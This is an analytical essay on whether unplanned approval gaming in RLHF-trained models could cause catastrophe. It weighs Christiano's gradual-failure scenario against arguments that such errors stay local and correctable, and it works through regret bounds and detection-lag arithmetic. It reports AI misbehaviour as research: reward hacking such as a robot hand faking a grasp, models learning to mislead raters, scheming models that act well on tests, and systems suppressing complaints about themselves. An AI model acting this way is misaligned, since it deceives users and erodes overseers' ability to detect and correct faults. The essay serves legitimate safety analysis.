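# Are errors from unplanned approval gaming local and correctable? An objection to AI catastrophe, examined

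## What is approval gaming without planning, and what does the objection claim?

Approval gaming means producing outputs that win people's approval but lack the quality that the approval was meant to track, such as a summary that reads well but misstates its source, or a program that passes a quick look but fails in use. The problem arises in artificial intelligence because developers train many models partly on people's ratings or comparisons of outputs, which makes the well-rated kind more common. If the people judging tend to make a particular mistake, training can also make outputs that are rated well because of that mistake more common, even if neither the developer nor the model intends this.

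Some researchers think that this process, spread across a society that relies on AI, could end in catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm to a whole society or more. Sceptics answer that such errors resemble defects in ordinary products. They occur in scattered cases, the people they hurt notice and complain, and companies, courts and regulators correct them long before the damage approaches that scale.

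### Training on approval

The best-known way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a numerical score, or reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and proposed learning the score from people's judgements. In the experiments, a person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video-game player, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The robot or player then learned to do what the reward model predicted people would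 prefer, while the person continued to compare new clips.

The method took little human time in these experiments because people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Making the comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. Nearly all of the reward during training therefore came from predictions of approval for behavior that no person had watched.

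The reward model gives each output a score r. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends on the two scores in this way:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points raises the chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. It uses no other evidence, so the truth of an output affects its score only as far as it affected what people chose. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but if most people make a mistake in the same direction, the reward model learns it as a preference.

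Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts without human labels. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Approval clearly carried a good deal of information about quality.

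RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF alongside imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that bases the reward on an explicit check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Human preference matters most where no such check exists, as with tone, advice and much open-ended writing.

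### Why approval is a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. InstructGPT shows how far the two can differ. This report uses "raters" for the people whose judgments go into training, whether they are paid evaluators or users pressing a thumbs-up button. InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's judgment on most comparisons, so no second opinion could offset a mistake. The contractors also could not see the setting in which anyone would use an answer. The reward model then replaced the contractors' judgments with predictions of them.

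Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, commonly put as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, real quality usually rises with the reward model's score at first, then peaks and declines while the score keeps climbing. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model earns higher scores on new examples too, but the higher scores no longer mean that its answers are more useful. Developers limit the damage with a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve the underlying problem, because the reward comes from a learned imitation of human preferences.

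### Selection without intent

In the standard example, from the 2017 experiments, OpenAI was training a simulated robot to grasp an object (a ball, in later retellings) while people judged clips of its attempts. The robot ended up holding its hand between the camera and the object, so it looked on screen as if it had grasped the object.

This behavior does not require a plan. Systems trained this way begin with random movements. Presumably some of these put the hand in the line of sight, raters who could not judge depth mistook the result for a grasp, the reward model learned to score it highly, and training made it more frequent. The network that controlled the hand turned observations into movements and did not need any notion of a rater or of deceiving one. OpenAI fixed the problem simply, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth. People who worry about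 approval gaming tend to remember the trick, and an objector can fairly ask them to consider how simple the fix was too.

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose that a language model often gets a hard question wrong, and that it phrases its wrong answers either hesitantly or confidently with a plausible citation. Raters approve the hesitant version one time in five and the confident version one time in two, though both are equally false. Training will move the model towards the confident version, even though nobody asked for persuasiveness. This is unplanned, or blind, selection, in which misleading behaviour spreads because training keeps whatever scored well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports such an effect in real language models whose developers did not intend it.

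Unplanned approval gaming differs from scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses that word for models that understand their own training process and perform well in it so as to gain power later. Such a model would also behave well on tests meant to expose its motives. It is not always possible to distinguish the two from a single output. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a chatbot falsely telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The chatbot might say this because it lacks the information, because RLHF rewarded agreement with what the user seemed to believe, or because the user's false belief would serve an objective it has. Shi and colleagues call this strategic deception only when there is evidence that the system has an objective and chose the falsehood to advance it. They call the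 rest "behavioral", and hold that it is limited to the training distribution (roughly, the range of situations that training covered) and responds to changed training signals, which favours the objection. The distinction is not always clear, since a model might come to flatter people because it represents flattery as the way to get good ratings. But the objection concerns the unplanned case, so a person could accept it fully and still fear schemers.

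### The catastrophe story

How could errors like the robot hand's end in catastrophe? The account that the objection mainly has to answer is the first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by one of the researchers behind the 2017 experiments. (Its second half deals with systems that seek influence for themselves, which is much closer to scheming.)

Christiano distinguishes goals whose success can be measured quickly from goals whose success cannot. Trial and error works well for persuading Bob to vote for Alice, because someone can try many messages and keep the ones that sway him. It is little use for helping Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Lowering the number of reported crimes differs from preventing crime in the same way. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue,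 and Christiano claims that machine learning will widen the gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for ones that improve the measured result.

If such systems were used throughout society, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. At first this might mean better policing. Eventually it would mean hiding information about failures and suppressing complaints, because doing so also improves both measures. Companies would at first profit from things consumers value, and later from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators.

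In Christiano's account, people do "for a while" recognise these problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. But the system grows more complex until repairing it is too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand that work, too, to trial and error guided by something easy to measure. The proxies then drift from what people want faster than people can notice and correct, and attempts at large-scale reform run into the combined pressure of millions of systems pursuing simple targets. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a time and well-informed observers disagree about whether the situation is good or bad. Eventually humans lose any real ability to influence where their society goes, which meets the definition of catastrophe given above even if no machine has attacked anyone.

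In the discussion below the essay, Christiano adds two qualifications. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the story describes a likely form of failure without predicting that failure is likely. He also thought the period of gradual drift might last only a year or so, because he expected AI powerful enough to cause catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a very rapid transformation of the world. That would leave less time to notice and repair errors.

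### The objection

Early versions of the objection appeared in the same discussion. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations have always chased what is easy to measure, that this does harm, and that people usually manage to keep it in check to some degree. He asked why AI should make it worse. Donald Hobson gave the example of an AI system told to reduce crime, which might lengthen the forms for reporting crimes so that fewer people file them. Humans would quickly see what it was doing, and the system would have to go through many such discoveries and patches before it found a method that nobody noticed. Hobson added that different systems would be optimising different proxies and that people would keep the power to switch them off. He expected any mismatch of goals to stay fairly minor, no worse than under modern capitalism.

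John Wentworth, a critic of RLHF, describes the repair process in a comment under his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He observes that customers see problems in AI products and companies have an incentive to fix them, that engineers log bugs and close them, and that firms hire testers to look for more. All of this happens without help from AI safety specialists. Wentworth accepts that this process will fix the problems people can easily notice.

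Put in order, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Locality.** The errors that approval gaming produces are scattered and largely independent of one another, so each does limited harm.
2. **Visibility.** The people affected by an error, or at least some of them, recognise it as an error and report it.
3. **Correctability.** Once somebody has recognised an error, those responsible can remove it before it does irreversible harm.
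4. **Bounded harm.** The harm done before the repair stays limited, for each error and for all of them together.

Therefore approval gaming without planning does not lead to catastrophe.

An objector has to defend these premises only for errors that could do great damage, alone or in combination. Some other mistakes will never be noticed, but they will do no more than waste someone's afternoon. Showing that the premises hold on average across all errors would not establish that they hold for the dangerous ones. Refuting one premise is also not enough to defeat the objection, because errors that are invisible but small and unrelated may be only a permanent nuisance.

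Correlated errors would refute the claim that errors are local. For example, one widely used model might mislead people in the same direction on the same subject wherever they ask, or models from competing companies might share a blind spot because their raters shared it. Frequent errors alone would not refute the claim, because even a million mistakes in a million conversations could be unrelated.

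The visibility premise would be false if people kept approving a substantial class of errors that harmed them. Showing this requires an independent check, such as researchers comparing the answers users accepted with answers known to be correct. The premise may still hold if only one customer notices an error, provided she can report it and someone believes her. Wentworth attacks this premise, arguing that RLHF fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to see.

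The telling evidence against correctability would be a known fault that survives retraining or comes back in a form the retraining did not cover. Correctability can also fail in a more mundane way, if everybody knows about the fault but the owners keep the system running because they profit from it or can no longer do without it.

A single error could refute the claim that harm is bounded if it did large, irreversible damage before anyone could act. Many small errors could also refute it if the uncorrected harm accumulated instead of fading.

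## Why expect such errors to be local and correctable?

Defenders of the objection can argue that in approval gaming, unlike in scheming, no human or machine is trying to protect the error. They can also point to the history of earlier tools, the gradual pace of AI progress, and the caution with which organisations hand over important work. Together these arguments make a good case that people can correct the errors they notice, but a much weaker case that people will notice them.

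### Faults without an adversary

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes several dangers that arise because AI systems seek influence. An ordinary fault, by contrast, involves no such motive.

Take timing. An influence-seeking system would behave well for as long as people could still stop it. Christiano expects the break to come once recovery has become impossible, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A blind fault appears whenever an input happens to set it off, which may be in a test, in somebody's homework or in a hospital. Suppose that a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, and that a company runs 50,000 trial uses that resemble real ones. The chance that the fault appears at least once during the trial is

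1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000

or a little over 99%. For a schemer that can recognise a trial, the chance may be close to zero however long the trial lasts.

Scheming AIs could also fail together without communicating, because a good moment for one to act is a good moment for the others. Unplanned errors aren't timed this way. If two independent errors each occur in one use out of a thousand, both will occur in the same use about once in a million.

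Such errors should also be easier to repair than influence-seeking. Christiano warns that testing influence-seekers for good behaviour can make matters worse, because they would game whatever standard the testers applied. By contrast, the robot that held its hand in front of the camera did not try to get round the lines OpenAI drew on the scene. People can also switch off the system that caused an ordinary accident once the accident is over. Christiano treats this as the key difference between ordinary accidents and his scenario, which leaves people with powerful systems they probably cannot get rid of.

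Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). A system whose plans would end in human extinction must account for people interfering with them. Otherwise, people will turn it off before it causes extinction. Shah therefore found it hard to imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving anyone.

All this is good support for correctability. It also gives some support to locality, because it rules out coordination as a reason for many failures to happen together. But failures can also share a cause, as when bolts from a bad batch are all weak in the same bridge. Christiano's own cascade of failures includes systems that break, without any plan, merely because a crisis has put them in situations unlike those they met in training. Trials tend to leave out unusual inputs like those a crisis produces, so an unplanned fault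 may well appear at the worst moment.

Errors can be hard to notice even when no schemer is hiding them on purpose, because blind selection tends to keep the errors that raters miss. The 99% in the example is only the chance that the fault appears during the trial, and somebody would still have to recognise it.

"No adversary" may not fully describe the first half of Christiano's essay. One reader objected in a comment headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, and the police example shows why this matters. A system that is good at reducing complaints may also reduce complaints about itself, even if it has no wish to survive, because fewer complaints is the target its owners gave it. Whether that counts as unplanned depends partly on how "unplanned" is defined. But the no-adversary argument clearly gets weaker as systems get better at predicting what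 people will do.

Shah allowed for something similar when he told AI Impacts that people might slowly cede power to systems that do things better than they can, until those systems run the entire economy and people have little say in it. He was willing to call this a loss of control over the future, and he noted that it could involve no deception. So Shah, who holds the no-adversary argument most clearly, grants that it does not rule out the slow catastrophe.

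The economist Robin Hanson defends the premise that harm is bounded. A principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check, as a patient relies on a surgeon. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah summarised an interview in which Hanson said that research on such problems tends to find bounded losses, even when the agent is smarter than the principal. If that is right for agents who pursue their own interests, it ought to hold for models that merely have bad habits. Shah agreed with most of what Hanson said but called the claim about bounded losses "crazy" for perfectly rational agents, and said that he and others had searched for papers on the point without finding many. Hanson's claim is therefore weak support for the premise, on which the whole conclusion depends.

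### The computer's diet

The pseudonymous writer grue_slinky made the case from history in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, written at the end of the 2010s. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for linear optimisation. Linear optimisation means finding the quantities of various things that make some total as large or as small as possible within given limits, where every contribution is proportional to its quantity. With this method and the first modern computers, people could solve a wide class of problems that had been out of reach.

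Dantzig also tried it on his own diet. He collected data with some care, then told his wife to feed him the diet the IBM 701 computer produced. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several more rounds also failed, and he settled for a common-sense diet.

According to grue_slinky, people usually apply a new tool as widely as they can, quickly notice where it fails to solve their problem, and stop using it there. This exploration rarely does large-scale harm. In the decades after 1950, people mostly used computers for problems they wanted solved. They went on valuing love, honour and justice, which no computer could calculate, although someone in 1950 might have worried that an age of algorithms would make people forget them. Anyone who expects machine learning to turn out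 differently needs to explain why.

One explanation is that Dantzig knew what a supper looks like, so he could reject the vinegar immediately. He would have had far more trouble spotting a problem with a menu of ordinary dishes that ran slightly short of some vitamin, and he might have eaten it for years. The computer also was not optimising for his approval. Training a system on which menus Dantzig accepted would have eliminated the vinegar early, because training on approval is best at removing absurd results, and he would have received appetising menus whether or not they were healthy.

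When Dantzig ruled out one absurd food, the computer recommended another, and he solved the problem only by ignoring the computer. He lost nothing by doing so, because it only made recommendations. Christiano's story concerns systems that act for themselves in a society that has handed much of its work to them, and there is no earlier case of that. Dantzig's experience gives good support to the claim that errors are correctable and their harm is limited when the errors are obvious and people can easily stop using the tool.

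grue_slinky raised two further doubts, without claiming that any of the three was decisive. If measurable goals really do crowd out the rest, the effect should have begun to show by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already in wide use, and grue_slinky saw no particular evidence of it. This was a reasonable thing to ask for. Researchers have since reported unplanned approval gaming in language models, so part of the evidence has arrived, though misleading answers in an experiment are a long way from a society losing its bearings.

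The remaining doubt was why anyone should single out ease of measurement. Deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had other weaknesses at the time, such as its need for massive datasets and its poor grasp of cause and effect, and one could base a disaster scenario on any of them. This criticism of Christiano's forecast has some force, but it matters less for approval gaming. More data and a better grasp of causes would also make a model better at winning approval, and would not by themselves change what the training rewards.

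### Gradual progress and early warnings

Shah is optimistic because he expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" estimate of about a 90% chance that things would go well without extra effort from people who work on the long-term future.

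Shah's 90% figure was his estimate of the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against humans, before he took other researchers' opinions into account. People often quote it without those limits. It leaves out the harm that approval gaming might do without an AI optimising against humans, so it is not a 90% chance that the objection is right. However, his reasons for the estimate also apply to the objection.

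Shah argued that if AI improves gradually, people can correct systems while they are in use. He expected failures far short of extinction to come first, and researchers to learn from them instead of making a superficial fix and releasing the system again. His example was fairness. After somebody noticed that AI systems were treating groups of people unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept the systems running in the meantime, which Shah thought was right for society because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. He may well have been right, but the example also shows companies keeping a system in use despite a known fault because it was useful, and with a more dangerous fault that would be a failure of correctability.

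About five months later, Shah wrote that he should have put more emphasis on his expectation that there would be warning signs the field would not ignore, and on the fact that the arguments for catastrophe were not watertight. He also said that much of his case depended on gradual progress. If AI instead advanced suddenly, he put the chance of doom at 70%, with far more uncertainty than his other estimates, and considered several of his own arguments "quite weak".

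He thought that he and more pessimistic researchers probably disagreed mainly about whether the field would solve problems or merely apply "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". He did not know why people's intuitions differed so much on this. A commenter on the newsletter took the pessimistic side, arguing that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something looks as if it works. This dispute is especially important for approval gaming, because a fix that only looks as if it works is itself an example of the problem.

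Robert Wiblin interviewed Shah for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, when Shah was leading Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence safety and alignment team. Shah's general view had changed little. He considered catastrophic misalignment (AI systems ending up with goals disastrously different from people's) plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but he knew of no compelling argument that it would happen by default. He still expected to notice problems in advance. Developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks of a week at most, so he thought the natural prediction was that models would learn to pursue short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals.

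That prediction is reassuring about schemers. It is less reassuring about approval gaming, which is one of the ways to grab short-term reward.

His account of repair had changed, and he now spoke from experience of doing it. In 2019 he had spoken of correcting systems as they ran. In 2025 he told Wiblin that a company has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, being safe, running fast and handling many languages. He said that a change meant to improve safety has unexpected effects on the other requirements, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, and each takes quite a long time. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic more than hostile, because they do care but everyone is busy.

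When developers need to react quickly, they mostly leave the model's weights alone and use outside filters, which they can aim at particular prompts or problems. This supports the claim that errors are correctable, because a company can update a filter much faster than a model. Shah added that filters cannot solve everything. It is easy to imagine a filter for requests about a banned subject, but a filter for confident, well-written false answers would need a way to identify which answers are false.

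He also distinguished between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Abilities grow fairly smoothly, so he thought a huge unexpected jump was unlikely. But a tendency to misbehave can change a good deal from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. He therefore wanted developers to test for harmful tendencies before every launch. This complicates the objection, since even if abilities improve gradually, a model may develop a fault that its predecessor showed no sign of.

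Finally, Shah worried that governance would fall behind. If AI speeds up AI research, he expected it to speed up safety research about as much, because the two kinds of work are similar. Governance needs different skills, and he doubted that the people who do it would want to hand their work to AI. He thought such an acceleration would probably take years. Even so, progress that is smooth relative to the computing power and labour behind it can take very little calendar time, and complaints, lawsuits and regulations need calendar time to work.

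### Trust earned in minor tasks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed account of why organisations would catch bad systems before they could do great harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to spread. They consider this the typical outcome but don't put probabilities on it.

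They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The evidence for such caution includes their earlier survey of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for instance in criminal justice and insurance. Most of the software still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

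Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to favor AI that people can control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Companies can audit systems before and during use, bring in a person when something looks abnormal, and make actions reversible. They can also build in automatic cut-outs, like the trading curbs introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010, a market plunge to which automated trading is thought to have contributed.

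These practices help keep errors correctable, because someone keeps the power to intervene, and they help limit harm, because a system's power to do damage grows only as fast as people's trust in it. But that trust depends on what people can observe. The robot thief fails its first errand because theft is easy to recognise. A model that writes persuasive but mistaken summaries may pass every early test in which people just read the summaries, and its good record will then be a reason to give it more important things to summarise.

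An example in the essay shows that early tests can mislead even without approval training. Epic, a medical-software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what a doctor had already worked out. Narayanan and Kapoor take the case as a reason why cautious institutions adopt complex models slowly. People could discover the failure because hospitals eventually find out which patients had sepsis, but many users of AI advice never find out whether it was right.

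Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that accidents do harm mainly locally, but this claim is about who bears the harm, not whether the errors are independent, as the locality premise requires. They make it while discussing rivalry between countries. They argue that a country that regulates AI badly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, so it has a reason to regulate better, and they point to nuclear power, where local harm provoked a powerful backlash in many countries. However, a fault in one widely used model could hurt people in every country at once, even if each country bore only its own share of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor favour decentralisation, which would help to keep errors independent, but they recommend it as a policy and do not assume that it will happen by itself.

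Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge several ways their optimism might fail. The rewards of AI might be so great that competitors deploy it without proper control. They answer that regulation has ended many such races, as in meatpacking and steamboats, but they grant that market failures are common without regulation because buyers find safety hard to judge. They exclude military AI from their analysis, and they say that in social media, market forces were arguably insufficient and regulators slow. They also accept that one company might become so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, since it "might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data.

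Lastly, they concede that people might adopt AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. As of 2025, they had seen no such rush in consequential work, and they named the rate of adoption as a key figure to keep tracking.

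## How quickly must errors be found and fixed?

The rate of adoption matters because a faulty system keeps doing damage for as long as people use it. A fault that spoils one recipe in a thousand could safely last for years, but a fault in the software that runs a power grid might do serious harm in an afternoon. Christiano expressed this mathematically. His result is the closest thing the objection has to a proof, although his aim was instead to separate the problem of giving a model the right objective from the problem of preventing sudden disasters.

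### The low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Drafting routine letters is probably low-stakes, but a job that would let an AI system seize resources or corrupt its own training within a day is not, even if the system has never done either. Shah, who summarised the proposal for his newsletter, liked that developers would need a measure of good behaviour that was accurate only on the cases the system actually met, rather than a perfect one in advance, because they could keep training the system on those cases.

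The formal version has a system make T decisions, one after another, and uses two further quantities.

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, supposing that the system makes all its later decisions well.
- k is the latency, meaning the number of decisions that go by before retraining can take account of a given one.

Their product, ρk, is the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it. If a bad decision costs at most $50 and 2,000 decisions go by before retraining, ρk is $100,000. Christiano compares the system with an aligned model, which is equally capable and does what people want. He argues that the system's total shortfall should be at most of the order of

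ρk√T

where "of the order of" means that the formula ignores constant factors. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks towards zero. Take ρ = 1 and k = 100. After 10,000 decisions the bound on the average is 1, which is no help at all, since no decision can cost more than 1 anyway. It falls to 0.1 after a million decisions and to 0.01 after 100 million. The system may behave badly for a while whenever its circumstances change, but it adapts, and in a low-stakes setting people can afford the cost of the adapting.

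The proof begins by assigning every loss to the decision that caused it. Let U(t, y) be the expected value of everything if the system gives output y at step t and behaves perfectly from then on. Call the system's real output y(t) and the aligned model's output a(t). Giving the aligned output at step t+1 merely continues the perfect behaviour that U already assumed at step t, so

U(t+1, a(t+1)) = U(t, y(t))

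When one adds up the losses from all the steps, the intermediate values therefore cancel, which leaves

total shortfall = sum over all t of [U(t, a(t)) − U(t, y(t))]

Each bracket is the loss from a single decision. This turns a long history, in which every decision affects the next, into a sum of separate losses. Mathematicians have studied such sums for decades in online learning, the theory of learners that have to perform while they learn.

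The square root comes from that theory. Suppose that training nudges the model's weights a little after each decision, in the direction that would have improved the result. Let s be the size of the nudge, D the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and G the steepest slope along the way. A standard theorem limits the total loss, relative to the best weights, to

D²/(2s) + sG²T/2

Small nudges make the left-hand part large because the model improves slowly, while large nudges make the right-hand part large because it keeps overshooting. Setting s to D/(G√T) balances the two and gives a total of DG√T, where DG corresponds roughly to ρ.

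Christiano works through the case k = 1 and says that longer delays are basically the same. His formula gives a larger loss than a delay has to cause, because developers could run k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. Each copy would make T/k decisions and lose about ρ√(T/k), so together they would lose about ρ√(kT). With k = 100, that is a tenth of Christiano's figure.

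All this requires a correct objective, meaning that the training signal measures the true value of each decision, at least on average. It also requires learning to behave as it does in a convex problem, which is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. A neural network's loss surface has many dips and ridges, and the theorem does not cover it. Christiano is not very worried about this. He argues that if training cannot find the best weights, this will limit an aligned model about as much as a misaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted this, but was prepared to change his mind if some did.

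Having the correct objective is the harder condition to meet. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true value of a decision, since it may depend on facts that won't be known for years. He therefore aims only to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people can know at the time. But on many tasks, the main objective available to developers is approval.

### What approval gaming does to the bound

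Suppose that training scores each output by approval and that approval sometimes overrates an output. The true loss from one decision then splits into two parts:

loss in true value = loss in approval + extra overrating

The extra overrating is the amount by which approval overrates the system's output, minus the amount by which it overrates the aligned model's output. Training reduces the loss in approval, just as the theorem promises, but it has no effect on the overrating, which it cannot see. If the extra overrating averages ε (epsilon) per decision, the total shortfall can be as large as the order of

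ρk√T + εT

The overrating term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, and overtakes the learning term once T exceeds (ρk/ε)². With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, this happens at 100 million decisions, or at a million with the tighter estimate of the loss from delay. Beyond that point, most of the possible loss comes from what the training rewards, and retraining more often on the same signal will not remove it.

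A popular chatbot would give 100 million answers quickly. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product lead. Even if each user received only one answer a week, ChatGPT would reach that number in about 14 hours.

Harder training can raise ε, because training favours outputs that raters overrate. This would help to explain the decline in real quality that Lambert describes.

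This weakens the objection less than one might expect, because the total value of the system's work also grows in proportion to T. If an aligned decision is worth 1 and ε stays at 0.01, society loses 1% of the value of the work for as long as it uses the system. A catastrophe would require ε to be large or to keep growing, or the losses to compound. Christiano himself thought that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate through many small steps that nobody understood.

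One commenter who later revisited Christiano's proposal thought existing techniques were already good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. The commenter is betting that ε is small and that developers will keep it small. Developers can do this by correcting the training signal, provided somebody tells them what is wrong with it.

### How long before somebody knows?

A simple model of one fault in one widely used system shows what the delay depends on. The model's numbers are illustrative.

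- N is the number of outputs a day, and p is the share of them that have the fault.
- q is the share of faulty outputs that somebody both recognises as faulty and reports.
- m is the number of reports the company needs before it acts.
- L is the number of days before the consequences of a faulty output show.
- R is the number of days the repair takes.

The system produces Np faulty outputs a day, which lead to Npq reports a day once the consequences begin to show. The company therefore has its m reports after m/(Npq) + L days. This is the detection lag, the time from the first faulty output until someone able to act knows of the fault. The repair lag adds R days. Multiplying the whole period by Np gives

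faulty outputs before repair = m/q + Np(L + R)

Suppose the system produces 100 million outputs a day and one in a thousand is faulty, so Np is 100,000 faulty outputs a day. The company acts after 1,000 reports and needs three days to fix the fault.

| Share recognised and reported | Delay before consequences show | Days until repair | Faulty outputs before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | none | 4 | 400,000 |
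| 1 in 100,000 | none | 1,003 | about 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 365 days | 369 | about 37 million |

When users recognise one faulty output in a hundred straight away, the company has its reports within a day, and three quarters of the faulty outputs appear while engineers are working on the repair. Faster repairs would then help a good deal. They would hardly help in the other two cases, because cutting the repair from three days to one would prevent only 200,000 faulty outputs, out of about 100 million in one case and 37 million in the other. The quick filters that Shah described shorten only the repair time, R.

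Popularity can favour the objection. The number of users does not appear in m/q, so a system with a billion users produces no more faulty outputs while the reports come in than a system with a million users, and the reports arrive sooner. Mass-market products lose this advantage when the consequences are slow to show. If a system's faults take a year to show, doubling its users will about double the number of faulty outputs that go out before the repair.

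Errors in AI advice could go unnoticed for a long time. A bad retirement plan can look sensible for decades, and a security hole in a program does no harm until somebody exploits it. Actual delays in detection have ranged from the few days OpenAI took to begin withdrawing an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 to the decades it took to establish that some ordinary products were harmful.

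If each faulty output cost its user $10, the losses in the table would come to about $4 million, $1 billion and $370 million. The largest would cause a scandal and many lawsuits, but society would recover. Slow detection endangers a whole society only when combined with something else, such as far more harm per output or harm that nobody can reverse.

The company could also act sooner by investigating after a single report. Even if customers recognised and reported only one faulty output in 100,000, the company would have its report within a day or so and finish the repair after about 400,000 faulty outputs. That is the same number as in the best case in the table, where the share reported is a thousand times higher. Companies rarely work like this because the one good report arrives among thousands of others.

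### Telling a fault from background noise

Suppose that the company receives B reports a day that have nothing to do with the fault. Some users dislike the tone, some have misunderstood the answer and some are simply having a bad day. Over t days the company can expect Bt such reports. If they arrive independently, the actual number will typically differ from this by about √(Bt), which is its standard deviation. The fault adds Npq × t genuine reports. Suppose that the company starts an investigation when the total stands z standard deviations above normal. It reaches that point when

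Npq × t = z√(Bt), or t = z²B/(Npq)²

Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated reports a day, and a fault is detected only when the total exceeds the expected number by five standard deviations, which would happen by chance only about once in 3.5 million checks. A fault that causes 1,000 genuine reports a day is detected after a quarter of a day. At 100 reports a day, detection takes 25 days, and at 10 a day it takes 2,500 days, or nearly seven years.

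The squared term causes this. When visibility falls tenfold, the company waits ten times as long for its reports if there is no background noise, and a hundred times as long if there is. If the system still produces 100,000 faulty outputs a day, about 25,000 of them go out before the most visible of the three faults stands out, and 250 million before the least visible one does. A fault that drew only one genuine report a day would take almost 700 years to stand out.

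Defenders of the objection can reasonably reply that companies can sort reports by subject. If only 1% of the unrelated reports concern the same subject as the fault, B falls from 10,000 to 100 within that subject, and the wait falls from 2,500 days to 25. Language models make such sorting cheap. The company would not need to guess the right subject in advance, because it could watch a thousand subjects at once and the chance of any false alarm in a given check would still be only about one in 3,500.

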